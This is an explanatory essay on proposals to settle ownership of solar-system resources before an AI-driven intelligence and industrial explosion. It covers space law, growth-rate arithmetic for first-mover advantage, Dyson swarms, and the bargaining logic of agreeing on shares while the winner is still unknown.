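# Proposals to settle ownership of solar-system resources before an intelligence explosion

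## What there is to divide, and who may take it today

Space resources are energy, matter and useful locations beyond the Earth, such as sunlight, metals, ice, orbits and the rim of a lunar crater. People use almost none of them today apart from satellite orbits, and few rules cover who may own them. Some researchers expect these resources to become usable within decades or less if AI automates research and then industry. They and others have proposed ways to settle beforehand who may take what in the solar system.

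Suppose one country has factories on the Moon that build more factories. They dig up lunar soil, refine metal and silicon from it, and make solar panels and robots to expand further. No other country has anything similar. The factories then begin to send machines to the asteroids and into orbits close to the Sun. This country is the first industrializer, meaning the first state, company or coalition to build self-expanding industry in space. Its rights to the soil under its first factory are disputed under existing law. The law provides little basis for deciding whether it owns what its machines reach elsewhere, or whether a competitor that arrives ten years later and finds every good site occupied has lost anything it had a right to.

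The worry behind the example comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They count the governance of space among the "grand challenges" of advanced AI, meaning developments whose handling significantly changes how good the future is. They argue that the first nation or company to take resources beyond Earth could turn a temporary technological lead into a huge material one. It could then dominate the others without fighting them or even making them poorer in absolute terms.

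### Why factories might follow from research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse set the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once robots and AI can build more robots, factories and power plants.

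MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that an industrial explosion would follow the intelligence explosion starts with research. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5 percent a year. On their model, a hundred years of technological progress would fit into ten if that effort grew about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which in the model yields more than three hundred years of progress. They lower this estimate because drug trials would still take time and laboratories need equipment as well as ideas, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

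Robotics would be one of the fields that speeds up. Today, machines multiply what workers can make, but a factory still needs workers, so at some point adding machines no longer helps much. Robots that could replace nearly all skilled manual labour would remove that limit, and the industrial base could then mine, smelt, assemble and expand itself. The paper gives two rough calculations of how fast this could happen. If automated factories take two years to build an equal number of new ones, but only three quarters of them are building factories, their number doubles about every two and a half years. A robot that costs $100,000, replaces a $50,000-a-year worker and works five times the hours would earn back its price in under six months.

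Neither figure is a forecast. The robot's return depends on the wage staying where it is, but the wage would fall as robots took over the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person, and they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable machines. As a guide to the highest conceivable speeds, they note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week. But fruit flies eat food that other organisms have already made, and a lunar factory would have to start from rock. Nobody has measured a doubling time for industry on the Moon. The argument does show that human labour, which has held back industrial growth so far, need not do so forever, and that even the slowest of these estimates is fast compared with treaty negotiations.

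### Energy, matter and places

Most of what there is to divide is sunlight. The Sun emits 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, according to NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun*. At the Earth's distance, this comes to about 1,370 watts per square metre of surface facing the Sun. The Earth's cross-section is roughly 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. (The "two-billionths" in MacAskill and Moorhouse is a slip that makes the Earth's share about four times too large.)

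Human energy use equals only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Industry therefore has room to grow here, but heat limits how far. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun would warm the planet by about 25 degrees Celsius. An industry that kept doubling would have a strong reason to move into space. They also calculate that solar farms there would supply more than a billion times the energy people use now if they captured a thousandth of the Sun's output and turned a tenth of that into useful work.

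A billionfold increase requires about thirty doublings, which would take 75 years if each took two and a half years, or 15 years if each took six months. This difference explains why researchers who agree on the physics can disagree about whether the question is one for this generation. Both estimates assume that growth never stalls, but no industry has yet sustained uninterrupted growth through thirty doublings.

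Matter is scarcer. The Sun holds 99.86 percent of the solar system's mass, according to Astronomy's *Michael's Miscellany*, and no one has a practical way to mine it. The rest weighs more than 400 Earths, but most of it is in Jupiter and Saturn, whose gravity makes it hard to lift anything out. There is much less rock and metal within easier reach. The Moon has about an eightieth of the Earth's mass, Mercury about an eighteenth, and the whole asteroid belt only a few percent of the Moon's. A rule that divided only sunlight would leave some holders with a right to energy but no material to build collectors from.

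Good locations are even scarcer, and some are already being taken. More than 10,000 satellites were operating in low Earth orbit by mid-2025, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. SpaceX's Starlink network accounts for 55 to 60 percent of all active satellites, according to *Space mining*, an essay in the online magazine The Space Review. The essay predicts that the first real mining will be for water ice in craters near the Moon's poles whose floors never get sunlight. One design, from 2019, would place mirrors on the crater rim to reflect sunlight onto a dome and melt the ice beneath it. There are few suitable craters with suitable rims, and whoever holds one controls a source of water, which a base needs for life support and which can be made into rocket fuel.

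The next resources after the Moon are the asteroids, which are rich in some materials that are scarce on Earth, and then perhaps Mercury. Mercury is small and airless, its gravity is a little over a third of Earth's, and each square metre facing the Sun there gets nearly seven times as much sunlight as one near Earth. That makes it a natural source of material for a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together catch a large part of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the general idea in 1960. A swarm can be built one collector at a time, and each collector adds power for making the next. Collectors near the Sun also shade whatever lies behind them, so the owner of a dense enough swarm would control how much light everyone farther out receives, including people on Earth.

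### The law in late 2026

The basic law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Under Article I, space is "the province of all mankind", and every state may explore and use it, with access to all parts of celestial bodies. Article II forbids any nation to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. A country with factories on the Moon therefore cannot annex it. The country also cannot avoid the treaty by leaving the work to a company, because Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

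Whether the country owns the metal it digs up depends on how one reads Article II. *Race for Space Law*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a pseudonymous contributor, Ari, describes two readings. On the narrow reading, a state may not take a celestial body as its territory, but the article does not cover material that somebody has removed. On the wide reading, nobody may own the resources, even after extraction. Ari thinks early drafts of the treaty favour the wide reading.

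The United States takes the narrow view. In a statement quoted by The Space Review, the American delegation told a United Nations working group, which has been meeting since 2021, that Article I recognizes a right of exploitation. On this view, operators keep their equipment and any rights against interference that come with owning it, but do not acquire the ground underneath. The delegation conceded that not all states agree. Norway and Austria want the group to look instead to the law of the sea, which treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind" and has an International Seabed Authority to manage them and share the proceeds. Belgium asks for guarantees that all states get a fair part of the profits, and Ethiopia stresses the equality of states.

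Several countries have passed their own laws on owning space resources. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own space resources they recover commercially, and in 2017 Luxembourg passed a law stating that space resources can be appropriated. According to Ari, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Liechtenstein have passed similar guarantees. In 2020 President Trump issued an order stating that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons. Freeman's October 2025 article, *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space*, describes how the two leading space powers have swapped positions on this question. The United States has dropped the idea of a commons, which it once championed. China used to reject the term as a tool of American hegemony, but its ambassador told the UN in 2024 that outer space is a commons.

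The United States has also gathered supporters for its reading through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles from 2020, which state that extracting resources does not in itself amount to national appropriation under Article II. Eight countries signed at the start. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2026) counted 70 signatories by mid-July 2026, and *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) announced the 78th in late October. That is a large coalition for a reading of the treaty that many lawyers contest, but SpacePolicyOnline notes that the principles apply only to governments and only to civil activities, which leaves out companies and national security.

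China and Russia have not joined the Accords. They are partners in a rival project, the International Lunar Research Station, which China plans to launch in the 2030s, according to the American Institute of Physics. Freeman cites a Chinese military and aerospace expert who, in state media, likened the Accords to the land enclosures of European colonialism. The United States and China, the two countries with the best prospects of industrializing the Moon first, thus have no common view of what the first to do so would own. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but it does not settle the question because the biggest space powers never joined it.

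### Where rules for mining run out

All these texts suit a mining operation in which a company lands, digs up some ice, sells it, and leaves the next crater to somebody else. The precedents are smaller still. States have brought back a few hundred kilograms of rock and soil from the Moon. President Nixon gave fragments of it to 135 foreign heads of state in 1973, but Ari observes that he probably did not think the law obliged him to, so the gifts created no legal custom of sharing.

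Under the American reading of the treaty, a miner may own extracted ore, but nobody may own the ground it came from. This distinction works while most of the ground stays in place, as it would if miners took a few tonnes of lunar ice. But a miner who takes apart a small asteroid, load by load, ends up owning all of a body that Article II forbids any nation to appropriate. Neither the treaty, nor the American act of 2015, nor the Accords set an amount at which extraction becomes appropriation.

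Rights against interference grow in the same way. The Accords provide for "safety zones" around operations to keep countries from harming each other's work. Freeman reports that sceptics fear these zones could lead to a land grab on the Moon, while supporters answer that signatories must still allow free access. The supporters have a fair case when the zone surrounds a single base. But if factories spread over a whole polar region, each with its own zone, free access to the land between them is worth little, even though no one has claimed any of it.

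Sunlight fits the categories worst. A collector orbiting the Sun occupies no land and removes no ore, and satellites have used sunlight for decades without anyone's permission. No court has had to decide whether a swarm of collectors dense enough to take most of the light appropriates outer space "by means of use". A lawyer could argue that it does, and another could reply that each collector is a free use of space, which Article I allows.

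Even if the common-heritage side won, someone would still have to set the shares, rates and limits. The UN working group might eventually set them, but 80,000 Hours calls it slow-moving. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 32-fold in the five years the group has already taken.

In the meantime, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that a leader could put huge solar farms in space and establish a presence that others find hard to challenge, even if its legal basis is doubtful. They also think that if an exclusive grab plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Under a vague rule, those countries have no agreed point at which to act.

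There are three kinds of proposals to supply the missing rule. Moratoria would temporarily ban taking or using certain space resources. Some would take effect only after a trigger, a measurable condition such as a set level of activity, and some would require changes to the treaties. Shares would give every person or every state a claim, meaning a recognized entitlement to part of the resources that exists before anyone can use that part. Auctions or lotteries could distribute these claims. Clauses in agreements about AGI would settle the division of space as part of a wider bargain over who builds AGI and who benefits from it.

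All of these proposals face two objections. The first is that a division made now might lock in today's distribution of power, and today's ignorance, for a very long time. Early rules can last, and 80,000 Hours cites the US Constitution, which has survived a more than hundredfold increase in population. The second is that the division might not last, because a first industrializer strong enough to take everything would have little reason to honour a promise made when it was weak.

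## How an early lead in space industry could become permanent

How much it matters who owns the solar system depends on how much power an early start there would bring. In the feared process, a country gets ahead in AI, automates its factories and uses cheap rockets to land machines that build more machines, until it has an energy supply that nobody on Earth can match. MacAskill returns to this worry in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), where he argues that the sheer size of the gain could let one country or company outgrow the others without military action. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

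Industry converts energy into power over others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) points out that military strength still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon while needing ever fewer soldiers.

Different countries could lead at different stages. The Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. A country that had fallen behind in manufacturing might also make up for it in rocketry.

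### From a lead in AI to a lead in industry

Binder estimates how fast an automated economy could grow if AI could do human cognitive work but nobody invented anything else. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. If robots could do the work, most output could go into building more industry, and Binder finds that output would then double about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. Growth would be slower at first because there are few robots and machine tools, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time.

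Robot production is now growing more slowly still, doubling about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output.

Binder's doubling time is also for an economy on Earth, where a factory can buy from hundreds of other industries. A lunar factory would have to import its chips and lubricants or make them on site, so his figure does not apply to the Moon.

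Would the leader pull away, or would the others catch up? Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed. Davidson thinks AGI could change that, because output would pay for more labour in the form of chips and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

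Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is the same constant for everyone. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate proportional to its size. Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/1,200 per year. After 18 years the larger one produces 600 and the smaller one 100, so a lead of one and a half times has become a lead of six times. Two years later the larger economy's output becomes infinite, which only means that something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy, must have stopped the growth by then. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

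Trade weakens the argument because smaller economies that trade with each other grow like one large economy, so a leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them all. The United States has about a quarter, though together with its allies it has more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

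Davidson considers copying a more serious obstacle. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services wherever there are workers and machines to direct, such as in German factories, so many of the first self-replicating robots might be outside the United States. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. One LessWrong commenter on the essay expects leaks to stop once AIs do the research, because no human would then know the important secrets. That may be true of research, but buyers could still take the robots apart to learn how they work.

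Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a RAND report, simulates a similar contest between two economies. In each, better AI leads to wider use, wider use improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of between three months and two years and drew the strengths of these feedbacks at random from wide ranges. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the head start's length. In the other runs, a longer head start mostly widened the gap. When capital could move quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one.

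These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma let the parameter for how strongly a technology lead reinforces itself take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal likelihood, and every positive value counts as an intelligence explosion. Five eighths of the runs therefore contained one by assumption, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The exercise does show that the length of a head start matters less than whether the lead reinforces itself.

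Davidson's second route to dominance is through space, which he says could make a temporary lead permanent. If new technology gave the United States 90 percent of world output, other countries would catch up once it reached the limits of that technology, unless it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources. He also claims that space could increase a country's share, turning 60 percent of world output into more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. This would require a winner-takes-all advantage, and Davidson leaves open whether one exists.

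### Thirty-one doublings

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an industry that used as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth would have to double about 31 times to use the Sun's whole output. The table compares two industries that double equally fast, one starting a year before the other.

| Doubling time | Time for 31 doublings | Leader's size relative to follower during growth | Final split of the Sun if each keeps what it reaches | Head start needed for 99 percent of the Sun |
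|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15.5 years | 4 times | 80 to 20 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | 31 years | 2 times | 67 to 33 | 6.6 years |
| 5 years | 155 years | 1.15 times | 53 to 47 | 33 years |

How much a head start matters after growth stops depends on whether the two sides compete for the same resources. Suppose both double in size every year and one starts a year earlier, so that it is twice as large as the other for three decades. If an agreement gives each side half of the Sun's output, the leader reaches its limit first, the follower reaches its own a year later, and they end up equal. Without an agreement, they compete for the same sunlight, and the ratio between them when it is all in use becomes permanent, leaving the leader with two thirds.

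A one-year head start does not produce a monopoly at any of these rates, because the leader has to be almost seven doublings ahead to get 99 percent. A small difference in growth rate can matter more than a one-year head start. If both start on the same day, but one doubles every 11 months and the other every 12, the faster one is about six times as large by the time all the sunlight is in use.

Power shifts long before anyone captures most of the Sun's output. An industry that starts with as much sunlight as reaches the Earth uses about two thousand times that amount after 11 doublings, which is still less than a millionth of what the Sun emits. A rule that took effect when somebody had captured 1 percent of the Sun's output would still protect nearly all the sunlight. But the first party it applied to would already have more than twenty million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth,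 and it is hard to see who would enforce the rule.

The count of 31 doublings also leaves out early growth, because it starts with an industry that uses as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, about ten thousand times what the world economy uses today. A first lunar industry with one gigawatt of power, the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 27 doublings to reach that size and 58 to use the Sun's whole output. The 58 doublings would take 29 years if each took six months, and 58 years if each took a year. Shipments from Earth could shorten the early part, while a shortage of some rare material could lengthen any part.

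### Launch, orbits, practice and mass

A head start of almost seven doublings would be hard to gain just by starting first, so much depends on whether the first mover has other advantages. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, and Davidson discuss several in Forethought's November 2026 podcast episode, *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)*.

The most visible early lead is in launch. SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, or 81 percent of the world total, while all other rockets together carried 537 tonnes, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026). Parrack and Davidson consider why the company could give the United States around 99 percent of global launch capacity once Starship, its much larger rocket, is in service. If everyone else stayed at 537 tonnes, that share would mean lifting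 about 53,000 tonnes a year, some 23 times what SpaceX lifted in 2025. Starship's fourteenth flight put about 52 tonnes into orbit, according to Eastmoney's *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report. With loads of that size, SpaceX would need roughly a thousand flights a year, or nearly three a day. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter puts the chance of even daily Starship launches by 2032 below 5 percent. Other countries will probably also launch more, so 99 percent looks like an upper limit for the next several years. But a country can get far ahead with a smaller share, and the United States already leads in launches, mass carried to orbit and number of satellites, as CSET's *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* notes.

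When launch capacity is scarce, its owner has some control over when others can start. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, argues that the supply of rockets has replaced capital and radio spectrum as the limit on every satellite constellation. A competitor without its own rockets has to wait for somebody else's. Parrack and Davidson ask whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" and lock rivals out of space altogether. The interceptors it plans to put in orbit for its Golden Dome missile defence might in principle shoot down rockets as well as missiles, though rivals could respond with jamming, lasers or strikes on launch sites. If the United States did lock rivals out, the split in the table would no longer apply, because the follower would never get to start.

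Commercial demand might pay for much of the early space infrastructure before anyone sets out to industrialize the solar system. Sunlight in orbit is stronger and nearly constant, which is the main attraction of putting data centres there. According to Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?*, the idea depends on Starship bringing launch costs down to around $100 per kilogram or less. A company that succeeded would own large solar arrays and the rockets to launch more, whether or not it wanted to dominate others.

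Orbital slots are scarce, and China has made a larger move than the United States to claim them. AlixPartners, a consultancy, reports that China filed for 203,000 satellite slots in December 2025 under first-come, first-served rules. But the United States has most of the rockets, so China may end up with priority under the rules while the United States has more satellites in orbit. No comparable filing system exists for solar collectors close to the Sun. The first to arrive there would have no claim beyond occupying the space, but latecomers would have to build around its collectors or in their shade.

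A lead in experience may be harder to close than a lead in slots. Machines in space have to cope with dust, radiation and large swings in temperature, and engineers discover many faults only in flight. An operator with a thousand flights a year can lose many robots and keep learning. Davidson's point about copying is also weaker in space, because a rival can buy a robot in a shop and dismantle it but cannot easily do that with one on an asteroid. Stolen designs and engineers who change employers would still help the rival.

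The largest advantage comes from making equipment in space instead of launching it from Earth. If the leader lands a thousand tonnes of equipment that can copy itself from local material, after ten doublings it has about a million tonnes, more than 400 times what SpaceX carried to orbit in 2025. At $100 per kilogram, a rival would pay $100 billion to match this at once by launching everything from Earth, before the cost of the equipment. It could instead land its own thousand tonnes and wait for them to double, which is far cheaper but leaves it ten doublings behind. In practice, the first machines would make only part of their own mass. Even so, if a factory made 95 percent of each new factory on site, every tonne launched would be enough to build 20 tonnes of factory.

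None of this guarantees one winner, because other countries can also build rockets and learn to run robots in space. But if the leader's rockets and experience kept everyone else out for seven years instead of one, yearly doublings would give it more than 99 percent of the Sun. These advantages matter most when growth is fast. With five-year doublings, the same seven years would give the leader about 73 percent.

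### Does Earth decide first?

Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, someone might take control of the Earth through superintelligent AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might take control of the solar system in the second stage through a Dyson swarm. The third stage, a contest for other stars in the galaxy, happens only if several powers still share the Sun. Stone guesses that the first stage determines about 70 percent of how the long-term future goes, the second about 30 percent, and the third almost nothing. The third counts for so little because whoever controls most of the Sun's energy can launch faster ships and interfere with everyone else's, an advantage that also applies within the solar system.

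Stone thinks work on a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. These are personal guesses, based partly on a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg about taking Mercury apart to build a swarm. In their plan, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last four years of a 31-year operation, so the contest is over who reaches the period of rapid growth first. In Stone's version of the model, the first mover's collector area grows about 80-fold in the first four years after the feedback starts. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival starting at the end of those four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

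One reader objected that nobody would sit idle for those four years. Anyone with the technology for self-expanding industry in space would also have it on Earth, and everyone who had it would be racing to grow. Because a one-year gap would be decisive, rivals with the same technology would not allow one. This is a reason to doubt that a gap would arise from inattention, but a country that lacked the technology, or had it but lacked rockets, could still fall behind.

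In reply to Stone, Davidson guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, without going to space. Energy use could double about 13 times before it equalled all the sunlight that reaches Earth, though heat would probably stop growth somewhat earlier. If every country doubled in size each year, a country with a one-year lead would still be only twice as large as its pursuer after 13 doublings. Davidson's guess therefore holds only if growth accelerates with size, as in his equation, or if the leader can keep its technology from spreading.

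The Forethought episode on the physical world covers the argument that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If this is right, a modest industrial lead could settle the contest on Earth well before anyone has built much in space.

Stone answered that a weaker power could leave the race on Earth and put its resources into space instead. No economy on Earth could match a Dyson swarm, so a country that trailed on Earth might still overtake the leader by building one. Parrack and Davidson similarly ask whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The strategy would be hard to carry out because the trailing country would have to divert a lot of industry from a race it was already losing, and the leader would have a strong reason to stop it.

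Davidson's two positions are more compatible than they first seem. Growth on Earth may well determine who is ahead, but what happens in space could still determine whether that lead lasts. By his own account, a lead that rests only on better technology fades when the technology stops improving, unless the leader uses it to take something that others cannot get later.

### When an early settlement would matter

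An agreement about space would change little if one country or company already dominated the Earth when large-scale space industry began, because the dominant power could keep or rewrite the agreement as it liked. An agreement would matter far more if several powers reached space within a few years of each other and none could yet coerce the rest. If two countries' space industries doubled every year and each country kept what it reached, one that started six years late would end up with about 1.5 percent of the Sun and the other with the rest. If they had agreed beforehand to split it equally, and both kept to the agreement, the late country would still get its half, six years after the other.

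A treaty that divided the solar system by share of the world economy would make a large difference only if the first mover would otherwise take more than its share. If each country would take about its share anyway, the treaty would leave the balance of power unchanged, although it might prevent some fighting over particular craters. A treaty that gave every country an equal claim would change the result even then, so the largest economies would like it less.

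The rule would also have to apply while the leader still depended on others for something, such as chips, customers or permission to launch. Sytsma's simulations suggest that this leverage can disappear quickly. In runs heading for a hundredfold gap, the follower took strong measures against the leader's AI and hardware once the leader's income was five times its own. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 percent of cases with one. The simulations don't include space industry, but a lunar factory that no longer needed supplies from Earth would similarly reduce others' leverage over its owner.

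Slow growth would remove most of the urgency of settling ownership early. If space industry doubled every five years, a one-year head start would make the leader's industry about 15 percent larger than its rival's, and governments would have generations to negotiate as the industry grew. An early settlement is most useful if growth is fast enough for a lead of a few years to matter and nobody is yet dominant on Earth.

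## The case for agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Powers that could each still come out ahead in space have a reason to sign an agreement now, similar to the reason people buy insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can make a deal that suits both only while neither knows whether the house will burn down.

Applied to space, the argument is that each contender should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything while nobody yet knows who will lead in space industry. The solar system holds so much that even a modest share would satisfy most aims, and a contest for the whole would waste resources and might lead to war. This reasoning holds only until somebody has won, because a winner gains nothing by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse stated a short version in 2025, and Moorhouse worked out a longer one in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*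 (2026).

### A sure share or a gamble

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes the choice facing the party most likely to win. He considers a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie much more desirable than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. Whether he is right depends on the value of extra resources to somebody who already has a lot.

Suppose value rises in proportion to resources, and all the resources together are worth 1. A guaranteed 80% share is then worth 0.8. An 80% chance of winning everything, with nothing for losing, is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, which is also 0.8, so the favourite has no reason to prefer either.

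If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, a simple model is to value a share at its square root, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much. The sure share is then worth √0.8, or about 0.89, while the gamble is still worth 0.80. The favourite would accept anything above 64 percent, since √0.64 is 0.8, and an underdog with a 20 percent chance would accept anything above 4 percent. Both sides therefore gain from any split that gives the favourite between 64 and 96 percent.

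If conflict would destroy some of the resources, both sides can gain from a deal even when each values resources in proportion to the amount it gets. If the favourite had an 80 percent chance of winning and the contest destroyed a tenth of the prize, fighting would be worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the prize to the favourite and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the underdog. The two could then agree on any split that gave the favourite between 72 and 82 percent, a range equal to the tenth that a deal would save.

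Moorhouse assumes that returns diminish faster. In his example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. The winner of a contest would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. He measures value by the base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the contest is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000.

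The table lists the smallest share for which a contender would give up the gamble if conflict cost nothing.

| Chance of winning | Value in proportion | Square root | Moorhouse's logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |

A contender that thinks it is 95 percent likely to win will want at least 95 percent of the resources if it values them in proportion to their amount, or about 90 percent if their value to it grows with the square root of the amount. It may well ask for more than this minimum, because an underdog with square-root values would accept a quarter of one percent rather than gamble on a 5 percent chance of winning everything. Even 5 percent of the Sun's output is about 110 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so a lopsided deal could make the weaker side enormously rich and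 still leave it unable to resist the stronger one.

The figures in the logarithm column also depend on how much less the loser gets than the winner. In Moorhouse's example, the winner gets 10,000 times as much as the loser. If the winner took the Sun's whole output and the loser kept as much sunlight as the Earth receives, the ratio would be 2.2 billion. By the same formula, a contender with a 95 percent chance of winning would then accept 34 percent.

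### How well anyone knows the odds

The United States looks like the favourite in space, given SpaceX's share of launches. But CGSR (2025), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded in its report on a workshop about competition with China that the United States has let its position erode badly and is poised to lose its long dominance, even though it has everything it needs to compete. Different countries might also lead in AI, factories and rockets, so it seems uncertain who will win.

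Moorhouse assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but rivals often overestimate their own chances. If each thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning, together they would demand at least 160 percent of the resources under proportional values and 128 percent under square-root values, so no deal would be possible. Under Moorhouse's logarithm, they would demand only 32 percent. Each would accept an even split as long as it put its own chance below about 92 percent, so even two very overconfident governments could reach a deal.

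Secrets also make agreement harder. A government with a hidden breakthrough knows its chances are better than its rivals believe, so it will turn down a split it would otherwise have welcomed. Rivals may take a government's eagerness to sign as evidence that it is weak. Insurers have a similar problem with customers who know they are ill.

When both sides do share an estimate of each side's chance of winning, Moorhouse shows that they should expect the gains from a deal to shrink with time. He measures these gains as the share of the pie left after each side has received just enough to give up its gamble. At even odds, the gains are 98 percent. Suppose the coming year's news will raise one side's chance to 90 percent, but nobody yet knows which side's. Either way, the gains will drop to 60 percent. If the chance rises to 95 percent instead, they will drop to 37 percent, and if it rises to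 99 percent, to 9 percent.

News could also bring lopsided odds closer to even, but on average this does not make up for the loss when the odds become more lopsided. The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms. Moorhouse answers that the underdog can offer it a larger share for signing now, which leaves both better off. This works only if each side expects the other to keep its word after the odds have changed.

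### Wealth, power and the cost of fighting

Diminishing returns are plausible for most human purposes. Somebody with good health, a large house and a hundred robots gains little from another thousand robots. Political leaders also have a lot to lose, and MacAskill expects those now in power to be reluctant to gamble on a new world order. He thinks the Chinese leadership might prefer a guaranteed good outcome to the risk that the United States wins and dismantles the Communist Party.

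Other aims keep benefiting from more resources. A person who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible gets about twice as much from twice the sunlight, and so does a person who hopes to live as a digital mind for as long as the energy lasts. For them, the gamble and the sure share are worth the same, so the only reason to make a deal is to avoid the losses from conflict.

A government that wants to have no rival at all is harder still to satisfy, because it values each additional share more than the one before. If value rises with the square of the share, a guaranteed 80 percent is worth 0.64 and an 80 percent chance of everything is worth 0.8. Conflict would have to destroy about 11 percent of the prize before such a government preferred to settle. The US government named its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* criticises this language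 for treating innovation as a zero-sum game. A slogan is weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, but relative power really is zero-sum. The size of the solar system is a good reason to share wealth but a much weaker reason to share power, because the shares add up to 100 percent however much sunlight there is, and a country with 5 percent may be at the mercy of one with 95.

It is hard to say how much a contest would destroy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a free-for-all among the stars, in which settlers might burn huge amounts of energy launching more and faster probes to arrive first, but says the size of this waste is unclear. Distances within the solar system are short, so the waste there would take other forms, such as weapons to guard collectors, or collectors placed mainly to shade a rival's. The loss might be small if each side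 could defend its equipment with few resources.

War is the better-founded worry. Militaries use satellites to detect missile launches and nuclear explosions, and 80,000 Hours points out that a country that lost them would be much less sure whether it was under attack. The United States, China, Russia and India are all developing weapons against satellites. A country that expects a rival to outgrow it permanently also has a motive to strike while it still can. If a contest carried a 5 percent chance of a war that left nothing for anyone, the value of the favourite's gamble would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 under proportional values, breaking the tie in favour of agreement.

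### Governments that do not believe in the prize

These arguments won't persuade a government that doesn't expect the resources to become available. MacAskill says that the relevant parties do not seriously discuss rules for space expansion, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years. The research community is also very small. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five study it with the very long run in mind.

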